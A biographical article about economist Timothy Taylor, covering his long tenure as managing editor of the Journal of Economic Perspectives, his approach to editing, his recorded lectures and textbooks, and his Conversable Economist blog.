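# Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives and author of the Conversable Economist blog

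## Education, newspaper work and the founding of the journal, 1982 to 1987

Timothy Taylor (born 1960) is an American economist and the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (JEP), a quarterly in which economists explain their research and its bearing on policy to readers outside their specialty. The American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional body of economists in the United States, publishes the journal. Taylor has held the post since before the first issue was mailed in the summer of 1987. He works from Macalester College in St. Paul, Minnesota. He also lists an introductory textbook, a popular guide to economics and several recorded lecture courses on *Timothy Taylor is…*, the page about himself on his blog, Conversable Economist.

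Economists know Taylor mainly through the journal. In 2025 the American Economic Association made him a Distinguished Fellow, an honor for lifetime contributions to economics. Its citation, *Timothy Taylor, Distinguished Fellow 2025* (2025), credits him with more than 150 issues under eight successive editors and attributes the journal's distinctive format to his hands-on editing. He reworks the structure, argument and sentences of the articles, while most academic editors mainly accept or reject them.

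Editing a journal is an unusual way to become well known in economics. In *From the Desk of the Managing Editor* (2012), Taylor pointed out that universities classify editing as "service", along with "faculty committees, student advising, and talks to the local Kiwanis club", because it is neither teaching nor research. He added, in a passage he also posted on Conversable Economist (2012), that some of his friends describe his job as "the guy who gets thanked" at the end of articles.

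### From Haverford to the *Mercury News*

Taylor graduated in 1982 from Haverford College, a liberal arts college near Philadelphia, according to the college's report of a 2008 panel on the financial crisis, *Alums Discuss Economic Issues and Election*. He returned in October 2011 for a forum on income inequality. *Alums Return to Campus for Discussion of Income Inequality* reports that he recalled two beliefs people held about inequality when he graduated. One was that it did not change. The other was the Kuznets curve, the economist Simon Kuznets's idea that inequality rises while people move from farms to cities and falls once most of them have moved. Taylor called both misconceptions. By the time he spoke, American incomes had been growing more unequal for about thirty years.

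From Haverford he went to the PhD program in economics at Stanford. He stayed a couple of years, left in 1984 with a master's degree, and joined the *San Jose Mercury News*, a California daily, where he worked as an editorial writer and columnist until 1986. (The economics column that he later wrote for the same paper began in 1989.)

In a May 2012 post on the economics site Econlib, the economist David Henderson recalled asking Taylor why he had dropped out of Stanford. They had met in September 1985 in Big Sky, Montana, at a conference for economists and journalists that Henderson was covering for *Fortune*. As Henderson recalls the reply, Taylor had reached the second quarter of a two-quarter sequence in industrial organization without hearing the word "firm", and thought that was a problem. Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies firms and how they compete.

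Henderson wrote down this quip from memory more than 26 years after the conversation, and it is not enough to establish why Taylor dropped out. The sentence Henderson quotes from Taylor's own essay mentions dropping out but gives no reason. The complaint is at least in character, and it is close to a worry the journal's founders had in the same years, that economists had become very good at discussing models with a few colleagues and less good at telling anyone else what the models were about.

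The library catalogue EconBiz lists work by two economists named Timothy Taylor under one name, "Timothy G. Taylor". The entry includes *From the desk of the managing editor*, which is by the journal's Taylor, whose middle initial is T. It also includes a paper on the costs and returns of Florida vegetables in the 1984–85 season and a 2002 study of trade within CARICOM, the Caribbean trading bloc, which are by the other economist. In 1984 the journal's Taylor was leaving Stanford for a newspaper job.

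### The gap between the journals and the press

Joseph Stiglitz, who later shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, proposed the new journal. In *The Journal of Economic Perspectives and the Marketplace of Ideas* (2012), written for its twenty-fifth anniversary, he recalled worrying in the mid-1980s that economists had divided into specialties and "sub-specialties, or sub-sub-specialties". Their members no longer shared a language or a body of knowledge and found it increasingly hard to talk to each other. He also worried that economics was drifting away from policy. He did not want a policy journal, and he describes the founders as deeply rooted in theory and empirical work, but he thought at least some economic research should bear on questions that governments were debating or soon would be.

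Stiglitz, Shapiro and Taylor's *Foreword* (1987) to the first issue acknowledges that economists already had plenty to read and explains why the AEA was starting another journal. The founders saw a gap between academic journals and the general press. Authors in the academic journals wrote for people in their own specialty and assumed they knew the latest jargon and mathematical tools. Economists who wrote for the general press dropped the jargon, but they tended to drop the research too and offer "their estimates of consequences and their political beliefs" instead. A labor economist curious about new work on taxation therefore had to choose between papers too technical to follow and opinion pieces that left out the reasoning.

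Given that diagnosis, it made sense to have economists do the writing. According to the AEA's 2025 citation, the founders hoped to work with economists "to communicate in their own words". They wanted specialists' own judgment of what a whole line of research had taught, and the people doing the research were best placed to give it. A journalist could have written readable summaries of new papers. The *Foreword* promised articles on general insights and lessons, with technical issues and particular models kept in the background.

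The founders also intended JEP's readers to be economists, calling it "a scholarly economics journal for the general audience of economists". That is narrower than the "non-technical audience" in the AEA's citation nearly forty years later, but it still seems the better description. The journal's current *Editorial Policy* describes it as filling only part of the gap between research journals and the popular press, and places it considerably closer to the research journals.

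Letting authors speak for themselves also suited Stiglitz, who wanted the journal to print a range of views, including ones the editors disagreed with. The word "perspectives" in the title stood for that commitment. He explains that individual articles did not have to be balanced as long as the collection was, and that the editors' job was to get each argument stated as clearly as possible. He admits he privately hoped that a clear statement would be enough to discredit some ideas he considered foolish, and writes that it sometimes was, "but not always".

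The AEA could fund a new journal because it was "flush with money" at the time, according to Stiglitz. Some of its members were also unhappy with the direction they saw the profession taking in the association's existing journals. A journal that more members could read would partly address that complaint, and it might bring theorists back into contact with policy people, and the various specialties with one another.

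### From the hiring to the first issue

Published accounts give three different years for the start of the journal because they count from different events. Stiglitz counts from 1984, when the planning began. The AEA dates the founding to 1986, and its list of the journal's *Editors* shows Stiglitz's term beginning that year. The first issue appeared in summer 1987, and the volumes are numbered from that year, so the 2025 volume was the thirty-ninth.

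Taylor joined the journal while it was still being set up. In 2012 he wrote on Conversable Economist that Stiglitz had hired him 26 years earlier, which would be 1986, and that it took a year to get the first issue in the mail. (In one sentence of his essay, Stiglitz writes that he, Carl Shapiro and Taylor all worked on the journal from 1984, but Taylor was still writing editorials in San Jose then.) When he was hired, Taylor was in his mid-twenties and had spent a couple of years studying economics in graduate school and a couple more working for a newspaper. This background was close to ideal for a journal whose contributors had to explain themselves to outsiders, though it would have been thin for an ordinary academic journal.

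Shapiro, also an economist, was the co-editor and signed the foreword in that role. The AEA credits him and Stiglitz jointly with the editorial leadership of the early journal. When Stiglitz left in 1993 to join the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, Shapiro succeeded him as editor and stayed until 1995.

The largest task before the first issue was getting articles. Editors of most academic journals wait for submissions and sift them, but Stiglitz wanted to choose authors who were good at exposition and to cover policy questions while people were still debating them, so he had to ask for papers. He calls this decision "unpleasant" because he would have preferred a more open journal, and he correctly expected charges of elitism. To guard against them, the founders deliberately chose a varied group of twelve associate editors to commission the articles, including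 Paul Krugman, Lawrence Summers, Hal Varian and Janet Yellen. By Stiglitz's rough count, somewhat under half of the 11 articles in the first issue came from the top ten or so universities. When he looked again in 2012, the share was nearer two-thirds, so the worry about elitism was reasonable.

Commissioning articles did let the journal cover recent events quickly. Much of the first issue was a symposium, a set of articles on one subject, about the Tax Reform Act, which President Reagan had signed only in October 1986. Henry Aaron of the Brookings Institution, one of the associate editors, did most of the work of organizing it. The contributors included James Buchanan, well known for his distrust of government, Richard Musgrave and Joseph Pechman, who viewed it much more favorably, and several younger tax economists whose views fell in between. Stiglitz says that by the time the editors commissioned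 the symposium, the claims of Reagan's supply-side advisers about tax cuts had already failed. The editors wanted to examine more closely what had happened to saving and labor supply, and to hear how the advocates saw the matter in retrospect.

Elsewhere in the issue, Mark Machina reviewed experiments that had cast doubt on a standard assumption in economics, that people choose whatever maximizes their expected utility (the value they put on each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). Gavin Wright asked why the American South's economy fell behind the rest of the country's after the Civil War and then caught up in the mid-twentieth century. William Barber wrote about the founding of the AEA and found that economists in the 1880s were already quarreling over mathematics and tenure. Richard Thaler began "Anomalies", a regular feature on facts that standard theory has trouble explaining,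 and Barry Nalebuff ran a page of puzzles.

The founders told readers in the *Foreword* that many of the articles had gone through several rounds of rewriting so that any economist could follow them. Stiglitz says that they "rewrote large fractions of many of the papers" and reshaped many more, and he doubts that any other economics journal intervened so heavily. This was somewhat at odds with the idea of economists writing in their own words, so the founders left an author's opinions alone and pressed hard on whether an outsider could understand them. Stiglitz gives Taylor's "hard work and mastery of language" particular credit for the result.

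Stiglitz recalls spending what felt like an inordinate amount of time on the journal's title, colors and design, and fretting over how it would look on a bookshelf. The editors wanted a modern, breezy look that would last, and they worried that their colors were too reminiscent of the television series *Miami Vice*. Later editors left the cover and layout essentially unchanged. According to the AEA, Taylor was a partner to the academic editors from the beginning, on matters from the cover to the choice of topics.

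The word "editor" covers several jobs at an academic journal. Stiglitz counts 14 people in the initial group of editors and associate editors, and lists the high offices they later held at the Treasury, the World Bank and elsewhere. The names in the *Foreword* show that the group consisted of Stiglitz, Shapiro and the twelve associate editors. Taylor signed the same page but is not among the 14. The 14 were established scholars, nearly all of them professors, who led the journal alongside their own research. They decided which subjects to cover and whom to ask for articles, and they were responsible for the economics. The managing editor edits the text of every article and runs production until an issue goes out to the members.

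The academic editors also change. Stiglitz served seven years and Alan Auerbach, the third editor, about one. The journal's current *Editors* list names Heidi Williams of Dartmouth College as editor, along with two coeditors and eleven associate editors. Taylor has a separate entry further down, the same division as in the 1987 foreword. His job is to read prominent economists closely, and on Conversable Economist he described it as putting questions to them "until they explain it all to me".

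## Editing the journal, 1987 to 2026

Most JEP articles begin with an invitation from an editor, but economists can also propose their own. David Autor, the MIT economist who edited the journal from 2009 to 2014, thought many economists wrongly believed that it took only invited work. In his annual report for the AEA, *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2014), he wrote that roughly six of the 41 articles published in 2013, or 15 percent, had started as unsolicited proposals. In 2011 the editors had begun publishing advice for people with topics to suggest.

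### From proposal to print

The journal prefers a proposal of two to five pages to a finished manuscript, according to Manusights' *The Journal of Economic Perspectives Response to Reviewers*, an online guide for authors that summarizes the AEA's guidance. The editors read each proposal and discuss it on a conference call. Some proposals are too specialized or too narrow, Autor explained, and others are good ideas that overlap with articles the editors have already planned. If a proposal looks promising, the editor and the author plan the article together.

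The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* has a policy against publishing highly mathematical papers or literature reviews. In a 2019 Conversable Economist post, *Advice on Writing from Amitabh Chandra*, Taylor wrote that the editors want an essay about an economic question, in which the author draws on their own and other people's research and explains the intuition behind the argument in words.

Most research journals receive finished papers. The editor sends each paper to referees, who in theory don't know who wrote it, and they recommend rejecting it, accepting it or asking for revisions. In another Conversable Economist post, *I Surpass Keynes 33 Years Plus One* (2020), Taylor pointed out that the referees can take months, the author can take months more to revise, and the referees may then want a second look. JEP doesn't use referee reports, so its editors have to trust their own judgment.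 Autor conceded that they tend to invite people they already know to be authorities, but he also saw an advantage in soliciting articles, because the editors can seek out someone with an alternative view or from a neighboring field.

The editors write comments on each draft, and Taylor edits the text for length and clarity. The author receives both and revises. Taylor recalled on Conversable Economist that when the journal started, drafts and edits traveled on floppy disks. Authors sent a disk by Federal Express, the editors returned it with comments and Taylor's edit, and the author revised the file and mailed it back. The typesetter also got a disk. Before cheap photocopying, an editor often had the only copy of a paper apart from the author's carbon, and perhaps marked it up by hand. Disks suited heavy editing much better because the author could keep working in the file Taylor had already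 edited.

The questions continue into the proofs, even for Stiglitz, the journal's founding editor. A proof dated March 14, 2012, of his essay for the journal's twenty-fifth anniversary ends with three queries for him. Two ask whether he accepts a few added words. The third reads, in full, "What idea?", and apparently concerns a sentence that calls Elizabeth Warren the initiator of "the idea" without saying which one. The queries are unsigned, so they may not be Taylor's.

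Authors must now also disclose conflicts of interest and, if the article contains empirical work, supply the data and code before acceptance. Under the current *Journal of Economic Perspectives* policy, they must describe any use of AI software in preparing the manuscript, including for drafting or editing. The AEA does not allow software to be listed as an author, and it holds the human authors responsible for checking what the software produced.

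With the Summer 2020 issue, Taylor had been managing editor for 33 years and one issue, passing John Maynard Keynes, who edited Britain's *Economic Journal* for 33 years, from 1911 to 1945. Taylor marked the occasion with a cold Diet Coke and a Conversable Economist post about how differently Keynes had worked. Keynes mostly chose from the papers he received, seldom consulted referees, and decided quickly. Lionel Robbins sent him a comment on October 31, 1938, Keynes accepted it on November 3, and it appeared in the December issue. He could also be demanding when a paper interested him. One paper led to 30 pages of correspondence, and he sometimes accepted an article while suggesting changes that would cut it by two-thirds. Taylor routinely gives every JEP article that kind of attention.

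### Writing for a reader who can stop

Taylor has written two essays about the job. *An Editor's Life at the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2009) appeared in *The American Economist*, and *From the Desk of the Managing Editor* (2012) appeared in JEP's hundredth issue. In his Econlib post, Henderson quoted Taylor's rules for authors from the 2012 essay.

Taylor's approach to editing starts from a motto that Barney Kilgore, who edited the *Wall Street Journal* while its circulation soared in the 1950s and 1960s, kept in his office: nothing is easier for a reader than to stop reading. Taylor thought the motto would terrify any editor, and concluded that an editor can help by acting as a proxy for future readers. Colleagues who comment on a draft usually read to the end because they have promised to. A labor economist who picks up a JEP article on taxation has made no such promise, so it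 helps if someone first reads the draft with the same freedom to give up and tells the author where they would have stopped.

Taylor therefore thinks authors should put four times their usual work into the introduction, three times into the opening paragraph of each main section, and twice into the conclusion. These multiples are a rule of thumb and aren't based on measurement, but the order makes sense. Readers decide whether to continue at the introduction and again at the start of each section, and those who reach the conclusion no longer need to be persuaded to keep reading.

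The economist David Friedman made a similar point in a comment under Henderson's Econlib post. When he turned his textbook *Price Theory* into *Hidden Order*, a book for general readers, he realized that these readers, unlike students in a class, could stop whenever they liked. So he tried to open each chapter with something, such as a puzzle, that would keep them reading to the end.

Clear writing seems to matter even at journals for specialists, who have to keep up with their field however badly people write. In an interview that Taylor excerpted on Conversable Economist, Amitabh Chandra, then editor of the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, a leading research journal, said he had been surprised to learn that clear and accessible writing was the best single predictor of whether a paper got in. He said referees become "grumpy and unreasonable" when they have to work out what the author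 did. Chandra wanted introductions that a first-year graduate student could follow, covering the question, the intuition for the answer, the approach and the findings, without a giant literature review. Taylor remarked that this was in some ways quite similar to his own advice. Chandra was giving an editor's impression, and people who write clearly may also have clearer ideas, so it is hard to know how much the writing itself affected acceptance.

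### How authors take it

Taylor's editing surprises many JEP authors, and there was reason to expect them to dislike it. In the 2012 essay, as Econlib quotes it, Taylor cited a 1985 remark by the economist Deirdre McCloskey that economists accept criticism of their facts and formal models because their training has accustomed them to it. But they regard their style as God-given, or at least highly personal, she said, and take criticism of it "as an assault".

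Taylor reported that over 25 years of editing, authors had, with "remarkably few exceptions," been receptive and respectful, and occasionally even grateful, rather than quarrelsome as McCloskey's view would have implied. They often told him it was a pleasure to get constructive feedback, which he took as a "not-so-veiled" comment on what other editors usually sent them.

Authors have some reason to be polite to their editor, and those who minded most may not have said so. But Henderson had much the same experience when he edited two encyclopedias of economics, after warning contributors in writing to expect the heaviest editing of their lives. Alfred Kahn, who wrote the entry on airline deregulation, told Henderson that he had flattened Kahn's style. Henderson agreed, but thought the style had needed it, and writes that Kahn took it professionally. Henderson calls two other authors "horror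 stories". Their articles never appeared, so an editor who judged authors' reactions only from published articles would miss cases like theirs.

Taylor later came across a remark that may explain why JEP's authors gave him so little trouble. *Reflections on Editing from Podhoretz* (2020), a Conversable Economist post, excerpts a conversation between Norman Podhoretz, who edited the magazine *Commentary* from 1960 to 1994, and his son John, its editor since 2009. John Podhoretz said that the writers most confident of their intellect have very little problem being edited, while insecure ones feel attacked. JEP mainly invites established economists, who have less to fear from a heavily marked draft than an assistant professor does. McCloskey could therefore be right about economists in general even if Taylor had little trouble with the ones he edited.

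In the same conversation, Norman Podhoretz said that good editors are rarer than good writers because the job takes both great arrogance and great selflessness. An editor has to believe he knows better than a specialist how to say what the specialist wants to say, and then do the work without credit.

### Whether explaining adds to knowledge

Taylor argued in the 2012 essay that knowledge has more than one dimension, and that people discover previously unnoticed strengths and weaknesses in ideas as they apply them and explain them in different settings. He disagreed with some economists who think that JEP, however well edited, adds nothing to economics because its articles, like lectures and newspaper columns, only pass on knowledge already in the specialized literature.

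Taylor's example, which Econlib quotes in full, is a prominent author whose first draft was too technical for JEP. The editors pushed him to cut back the algebra and explain in words. He did, and in a note with the revision he said that explaining his technical demonstration had helped him understand it better. Taylor counted this among the nicest compliments the journal's editing ever received.

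Taylor does not say what the author came to understand, but it is easy to see how this could happen. Someone can correctly derive a model's conclusion from its assumptions without asking which assumption matters most. Explaining the same argument in words requires the author to say who does what and why, which makes it obvious if the whole result depends on one assumption.

An economist can't judge whether a result applies to the case at hand without knowing which assumptions it depends on. The rewriting therefore mattered, though a defender of the narrower view could object that it changed only one man's grasp of the theorem and not its truth. Taylor also drew on McCloskey's earlier work, *The Rhetoric of Economics* (1983), for the point that economists persuade one another with metaphors, appeals to authority and common sense, toy models and well-chosen real-world episodes as well as proofs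 and regressions, which would make the words part of the argument.

Prose can also hide a gap in an argument. In a comment under Henderson's post, a reader who signed as Tracy W described an article on the Indian caste system. Its central claim was that people who refuse to do some kinds of work because it would pollute them get a better bargaining position with those who do it for them. The reader went over this several times, found it unbelievable, and thought a formal game-theory model would have made it much easier to judge. This is a good objection to doing without mathematics altogether, but it applies less to Taylor's example, where the author had already done the algebra before adding the prose. Many JEP authors are in that position, since they are explaining research that they or others have published elsewhere. One grateful note shows that the rewriting can teach an author something,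 but not how often it does.

### The record by 2025

By the time of Autor's 2014 report, Taylor worked from Macalester College, while the assistant editor, Ann Norman, worked at the AEA's office in Pittsburgh. Autor thanked the college for administrative and computer support. Macalester's website lists its *Journal of Economic Perspectives* page under the economics department's research rather than "service," the label Taylor had complained about.

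Taylor has worked with eight editors of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, seven of whom have left. According to the dates on the masthead, none of those seven stayed longer than about seven years, so Taylor has provided most of the continuity. When the Spring 2026 issue came out, Taylor (2026) wrote that his household knows it as issue #156.

The American Economic Association reported that the journal ranked 12th on the combined impact measure of RePEc, a database of economics research, and 10th among economics journals on Google Scholar. Almost all the journals ahead of it were older, often by decades. These rankings are based on citations, which the founders had worried early on that the journal might not attract. Stiglitz recalled wondering whether a journal that put good writing first would be widely cited or only "read for amusement".

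Citations are much weaker evidence of Taylor's own contribution. JEP publishes well-known economists on broad subjects, and the AEA has made every issue free online, so the articles would be cited even if nobody had edited the prose. Stiglitz called citations a "distorted measure" and had expected the articles to have a more indirect influence, by shaping how people think.

The best evidence of Taylor's part in the journal's success comes from the editors who worked with him. In his outgoing report of 2003, Alan Krueger called him "the real glue that holds the Journal together" and said that economics owed him a great debt for widening the reach of all its branches. In 2014, Autor credited Taylor with persuading authors to rewrite "with vigor, verve, and skill", and with showing that an editor can make a paper clearer while keeping the author's voice.

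Autor was well placed to judge, having overseen articles from commission to print, but he was also a colleague writing an annual report, where editors customarily thank the staff. When Keynes retired, his successors praised his editing in the *Economic Journal*. Taylor later commented on Conversable Economist that this was partly what people say when someone leaves a job, though probably also partly sincere. In 2003, however, Krueger was the one leaving, and Taylor was staying. Keynes's successors had added that only contributors could know how much of the printed text was their own, and that even they might not. Comparing JEP contributors' first drafts with the published articles would show how much Taylor changed more reliably than his colleagues' praise does.

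The AEA, which publishes the journal and so benefits from Taylor's editing, elected him a Distinguished Fellow in 2025, largely for this work. In its citation, the AEA wrote that his editing has helped countless economists communicate better, with "likely spillovers across the profession". That is plausible, given how many economists he has edited, but nobody has checked whether they write more clearly in their next paper for another journal.

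## Columns, lectures, textbooks and the blog, 1989 to 2026

Two years after the first issue of JEP, Taylor began writing an economics opinion column for his former employer, the *San Jose Mercury News*. He wrote it until 1997, according to *About Timothy Taylor*, a profile on The Great Courses Plus, which carried his lectures. During those years he also taught introductory economics, first at Stanford and later at the University of Minnesota, and much of his later work for people outside economics grew out of those classes.

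Taylor described how he came to record his lectures in *The "Instant Economist"* (2012), a post on his blog. In the late 1980s he helped Stiglitz put together an introductory textbook, which led to teaching large lecture classes at Stanford. A few years later the university got a Pew Foundation grant to bring over young diplomats from eastern Europe, many of whom had trained for a Soviet diplomatic apparatus that no longer existed. Taylor taught them a 15-hour version of the introductory course without the technical parts. Then the Teaching Company, a firm near Washington that sells recorded courses to adults, asked him to record his Stanford course. He had never heard of the company, but his notes for the diplomats were nearly ready to use, so he said yes.

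The company called because Stanford students had voted him the outstanding teacher of a large lecture class. The University of Minnesota's economics department named him a Distinguished Lecturer. Master's students at the university's Humphrey Institute of Public Affairs voted him Teacher of the Year in 1997, according to the preface to OpenStax's *Principles of Economics*, a free textbook based on his own. Student votes are better evidence that people enjoyed a course than that they learned from it, but enjoyment matters a good deal for recorded lectures because nobody has to finish them.

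### Economics without a blackboard

Taylor recorded the first course in 1994 (one of his later posts gives 1995). David Dahl, a regional economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reviewed the audio version in *Economics* (1997). It had twenty 45-minute lectures. Dahl was about to teach an introductory class, 37 years after taking one, and had ordered the tapes to calm his nerves. He was impressed that Taylor could make the subject clear without a blackboard, which most economics teachers depend on.

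Taylor relied on examples and repetition. He opened his lectures with the making of a wooden pencil, an example Milton Friedman had also used to show how markets coordinate people who never meet. In the second lecture he drilled listeners in supply and demand, and in later ones he used the same reasoning to explain wages and interest rates. He called prices messengers because they reflect underlying supply and demand, and he warned against shooting the messenger with rent controls, minimum wages or farm price subsidies.

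At the end of the microeconomics half of his lectures, Taylor gave listeners a procedure for thinking about any price or quantity they disliked. They should first ask whether it came from a market that was working or one that had broken down. If the market was working, the government could try to shift supply or demand, but it shouldn't set the price itself. If the market had broken down, for example because a factory's pollution harmed people who had no say, the government should fix that breakdown. On this reasoning, a city with high rents would do better to encourage building than to cap rents. Dahl wrote that the passage strongly influenced how he taught the subject.

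To teach economic growth, Taylor had students vote on whether they would rather have a middle-class income of $35,000 today or the same income with the technology and living standards of 1925. They chose the present by two to one, and Dahl got a similar result in his own classes. The vote works well because students have to explain their choice. They soon see that growth means new things to buy as well as more money, since nobody in 1925 could buy antibiotics at any price.

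A second course, *Contemporary Economic Issues*, had 48 half-hour lectures on policy questions. Dahl (1999) listened to twelve of them and found that Taylor typically defined the issue, gave the main facts, compared the policy options and ended with his own observations. In the lecture on schools, Taylor pointed out that SAT scores had peaked in 1969, fallen until 1980 and then stayed flat, while the number of pupils per teacher had dropped from 26 to about 17. He concluded that more money could help schools but wouldn't necessarily do so. (Average SAT scores also depend on which students take the test, so they measure school quality only roughly.) Dahl's one complaint was that some lectures missed a chance to teach general principles. For example, Taylor explained that every way of saving Social Security meant higher taxes or lower benefits, but he didn't connect this to the principle that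 there is no free lunch.

By 2011 Taylor had made enough of these courses to leave out most of the standard topics. His Conversable Economist post *Unexpected Economics* (2011) announced 24 lectures that barely touched on inflation, unemployment or trade and dealt instead with subjects such as kidney sales, religion, traffic and obesity. Taylor noted that these subjects would not surprise economists, who had studied them for years. The lectures were for people with no background in economics who had the patience to let a lecturer develop a topic.

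### The radical middle

In 2000 Taylor published *Updating America's Social Contract* with Rudolph Penner and Isabel Sawhill. The book's policy agenda covered productivity growth, income inequality and the aging of the baby-boom generation. They had prepared the 190-page volume for the American Assembly, a policy forum at Columbia University, as background for a meeting of 48 leaders in Atlanta in June 1999. Penner had worked for Presidents Nixon and Ford and directed the Congressional Budget Office, and Sawhill had served in the Carter and Clinton administrations.

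Their opening chapter is titled "An Agenda for the Radical Middle". Sawhill explained the phrase after the 2000 election in a PBS discussion with Penner, *What's on the Mind of the "Radical Middle"?* She said centrists needed to argue for their views as strenuously as the far right and far left argued for theirs. "Radical" therefore described mostly how hard they should argue, since the policies were fairly moderate. She and Penner both thought the government had promised older people more than it could afford, and wanted to make work pay better for people on low incomes. Penner favored moving part of Social Security into individual accounts. Sawhill was open to the idea but worried about the cost and the risk to individuals.

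Taylor wasn't on the program, so the program is better evidence of his coauthors' views than of his. But Sawhill credited him with much of the thinking on productivity and with emphasizing throughout the book that productivity came mainly from the private sector. She added that all three agreed government could help at the margins. She thought it could help most by avoiding large deficits, which use up savings that could otherwise pay for private investment.

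### A textbook that students could afford

Taylor's *Principles of Economics* came out in 2007 as a free download from Freeload Press, a small Minnesota publisher, though Taylor dates the first edition to 2008. Advertisers paid for the publisher's books. According to Book Business' *Freeload Press* (2007), the advertisers ranged from makers of study guides to credit card companies, and their "StudyBreak Ads" appeared at natural breaks in the text. A post on Econlib (2007) described the ads as a minimal hassle and Taylor's book as "fairly standard, middle-of-the road". One commenter, who had downloaded a book from the site, was less happy with the ads and reported three pages of them in a nine-page chapter.

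The book was for college students, including the many who would never take another economics course. A promotional description in MERLOT, a catalogue of online teaching materials, stresses step-by-step explanations and the economic terms students would meet in the news. Taylor spread international examples throughout the book, whereas older textbooks had saved them for the last chapter or two.

The second edition, in 2011, came from another small company, Textbook Media, and was no longer free. Econlib (2011) quoted Taylor on the prices, which ran from $17 for online access to $33 with a black-and-white paperback. He said the company kept costs down by having no sales force to take professors to lunch. The post pointed out that this strategy was difficult because professors, who choose the textbooks, gain nothing by picking a cheaper one for their students to buy. An instructor who had stopped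 assigning textbooks to his roughly 600 students commented that 5 to 10 percent of those in the introductory course bought access to Taylor's anyway, as a reference.

OpenStax, a nonprofit publisher at Rice University, then acquired the rights to the second edition and made a free textbook from it. OpenStax kept Taylor's review questions and some of his boxes on common misunderstandings, and added case studies, worked problems and other exercises. It named Taylor and Steven Greenlaw of the University of Mary Washington as senior contributing authors. The current edition, *Principles of Economics 3e*, keeps the earlier editions' organization but no longer lists Taylor as an author.

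Taylor kept revising his own version, which reached a fifth edition in 2020. In the Conversable Economist post *Greg Mankiw on Textbooks and Some Reactions* (2019), he wrote that he preferred his version to the shortened and reorganized OpenStax book, though other instructors might disagree or choose the OpenStax book because it was free. He thought the larger difference in quality was in the test banks, slides and other supporting materials, in which commercial publishers invest heavily.

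Taylor was responding to an essay by Greg Mankiw, who wrote two leading textbooks and thought the introductory course should mainly produce well-informed citizens. Taylor wasn't sure that Mankiw's book or his own did this. People who took the course years ago tend to remember solving graphical exercises, he wrote, and it wasn't obvious to him that the course would have helped them follow the news about the Great Recession or the 2010 health care law. "We keep ramming stuff into it," he wrote of the course. Every textbook reader has a favorite topic to add that would take only one more page. Taylor would happily let instructors drop consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, because many beginners struggle with areas under curves.

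### *The Instant Economist*

Taylor had more freedom in *The Instant Economist*, which Penguin published in January 2012. He wrote it for people who had asked him, at conferences and cocktail parties, for "just one book" that explained economics. He condensed the 18 hours of the latest Teaching Company course into 36 short chapters and updated the material to cover the Great Recession. In *Plaudits for The Instant Economist*, Taylor (2013) reprinted a review from *Choice*, a magazine for academic librarians, in which the reviewer counted only two graphs in the book. *Choice* named it an Outstanding Academic Title, and *Library Journal* listed it among the best business books of 2012.

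Taylor told readers that the book wasn't slanted toward either party and that economics was a framework for pursuing answers. Brian Belen, a graduate student whose review Taylor excerpted, said Taylor handled policy disputes by asking, for example, whether the minimum wage should be higher or lower, and then presenting both sides with some statistics. In the 1990s lectures Dahl heard, Taylor used the minimum wage mainly as an example of shooting the messenger, although he allowed that it might have made sense in the 1930s. Judging by the two reviewers' descriptions, the later treatment seems more balanced.

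In 2018 Taylor recorded 90 podcasts on the same material, each 15 minutes long, for Ximalaya, a Chinese company. They explained introductory terms with examples from China's economy.

### The blog

Taylor published the first posts on Conversable Economist on May 17, 2011. He took the name from David Hume's 1742 essay "Of Essay Writing", in which Hume lamented the separation of the "learned" world from the "conversable" one, meaning people who enjoy company and talk. As Taylor explains in the blog's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Hume thought the separation hurt books as well as conversation, which sank into gossip without some history, politics or philosophy to discuss. Hume called himself an ambassador from learning to conversation, and Taylor wanted to do the same for economics. JEP's founders had seen a similar gap, but their journal was mainly for other economists.

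In Conversable Economist's *I Want to Be Your Weak Tie* (2011), Taylor explained the blog's purpose using an idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Close friends mostly know the same people and hear the same news, so an acquaintance is more likely to tell you something new. Taylor imagined a colleague asking on the way to lunch whether he had read anything interesting lately. A typical post would link to a report, quote a paragraph or two and reproduce some figures, sometimes with his own thoughts. In his first annual report, on Conversable Economist (2012), he listed the Federal Reserve banks, government agencies, the World Bank and think tanks among his sources, and said his job at JEP gave him an eclectic reading list.

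Taylor has given much the same reasons for blogging over the years. In January 2022 he wrote on Conversable Economist that the blog was an outlet that spared his family and friends from hearing too much about economics, a way to find things he had read months earlier, and a commitment device that forced him to read reports he might otherwise skim. He admitted that these reasons would not have kept him going without readers. He also explained in economic terms why he held back his opinions, saying that the web already had so much partisan writing that one more contributor added almost nothing.

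Conversable Economist has no reader comments. Taylor says he doesn't have the time to monitor them or the willpower to leave them unmonitored, so he asks readers to email him. In the post *1,000 Conversable Posts* (2015), he called the blog an unpaid hobby. He added a donation link in the summer of 2021, ten years after he started the blog, and promised to keep it free to read.

The blog averaged about 500 page views a day in late 2011 and had reached 2 million in total by February 2015. Taylor stopped counting some time after the total passed 10 million. He reports that thousands more people subscribe by email or RSS or read the posts on LinkedIn. These figures are his own, and page views don't show how many regular readers he has.

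Taylor had always been fascinated by the old newspaper columnists who wrote five or six columns a week, and wondered if he could do the same. By the blog's fifth anniversary he had written over 1,300 posts, about five a week, but he wasn't entirely happy with them. Conversable Economist's *Mayfly Years* (2016) quotes the novelist Evelyn Waugh's advice to the monk Thomas Merton to put every piece of writing aside for a month and then examine each sentence. Taylor wrote that this sort of advice made his heart hurt. He wrote many posts an hour before bedtime and often published them without rereading, taking far less care than he does with a JEP article. He resolved to aim for three or four a week. The total had passed 3,000 by early 2025, so he seems to have slowed to about four.

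### From one post to the journal's reading list

*US Manufacturing Jobs*, which Taylor posted on September 21, 2026, shows how he works. His source was an *Economic Commentary* by Vittoria Dicandia, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland published the same day. He gave some background first, starting with a figure that shows the total number of manufacturing jobs as roughly flat from the 1970s to 2000, falling until about 2010 and roughly flat since. He briefly gave three reasons for the fall: imports from China, workers moving into house-building during the housing boom, and robots. He linked to a JEP article for the second reason.

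He then showed manufacturing jobs as a share of all US jobs. The share fell from about 26 percent in 1970 to 13 percent in 2000, while the number of manufacturing jobs hardly changed, so total employment must have roughly doubled. Taylor concluded that manufacturing's decline as a source of jobs was a long process that sped up only a little after 2000. This is his own judgment, though he doesn't label it as one. Someone concerned with the factory workers who lost their jobs in the decade after 2000 would have good reason to prefer the first figure.

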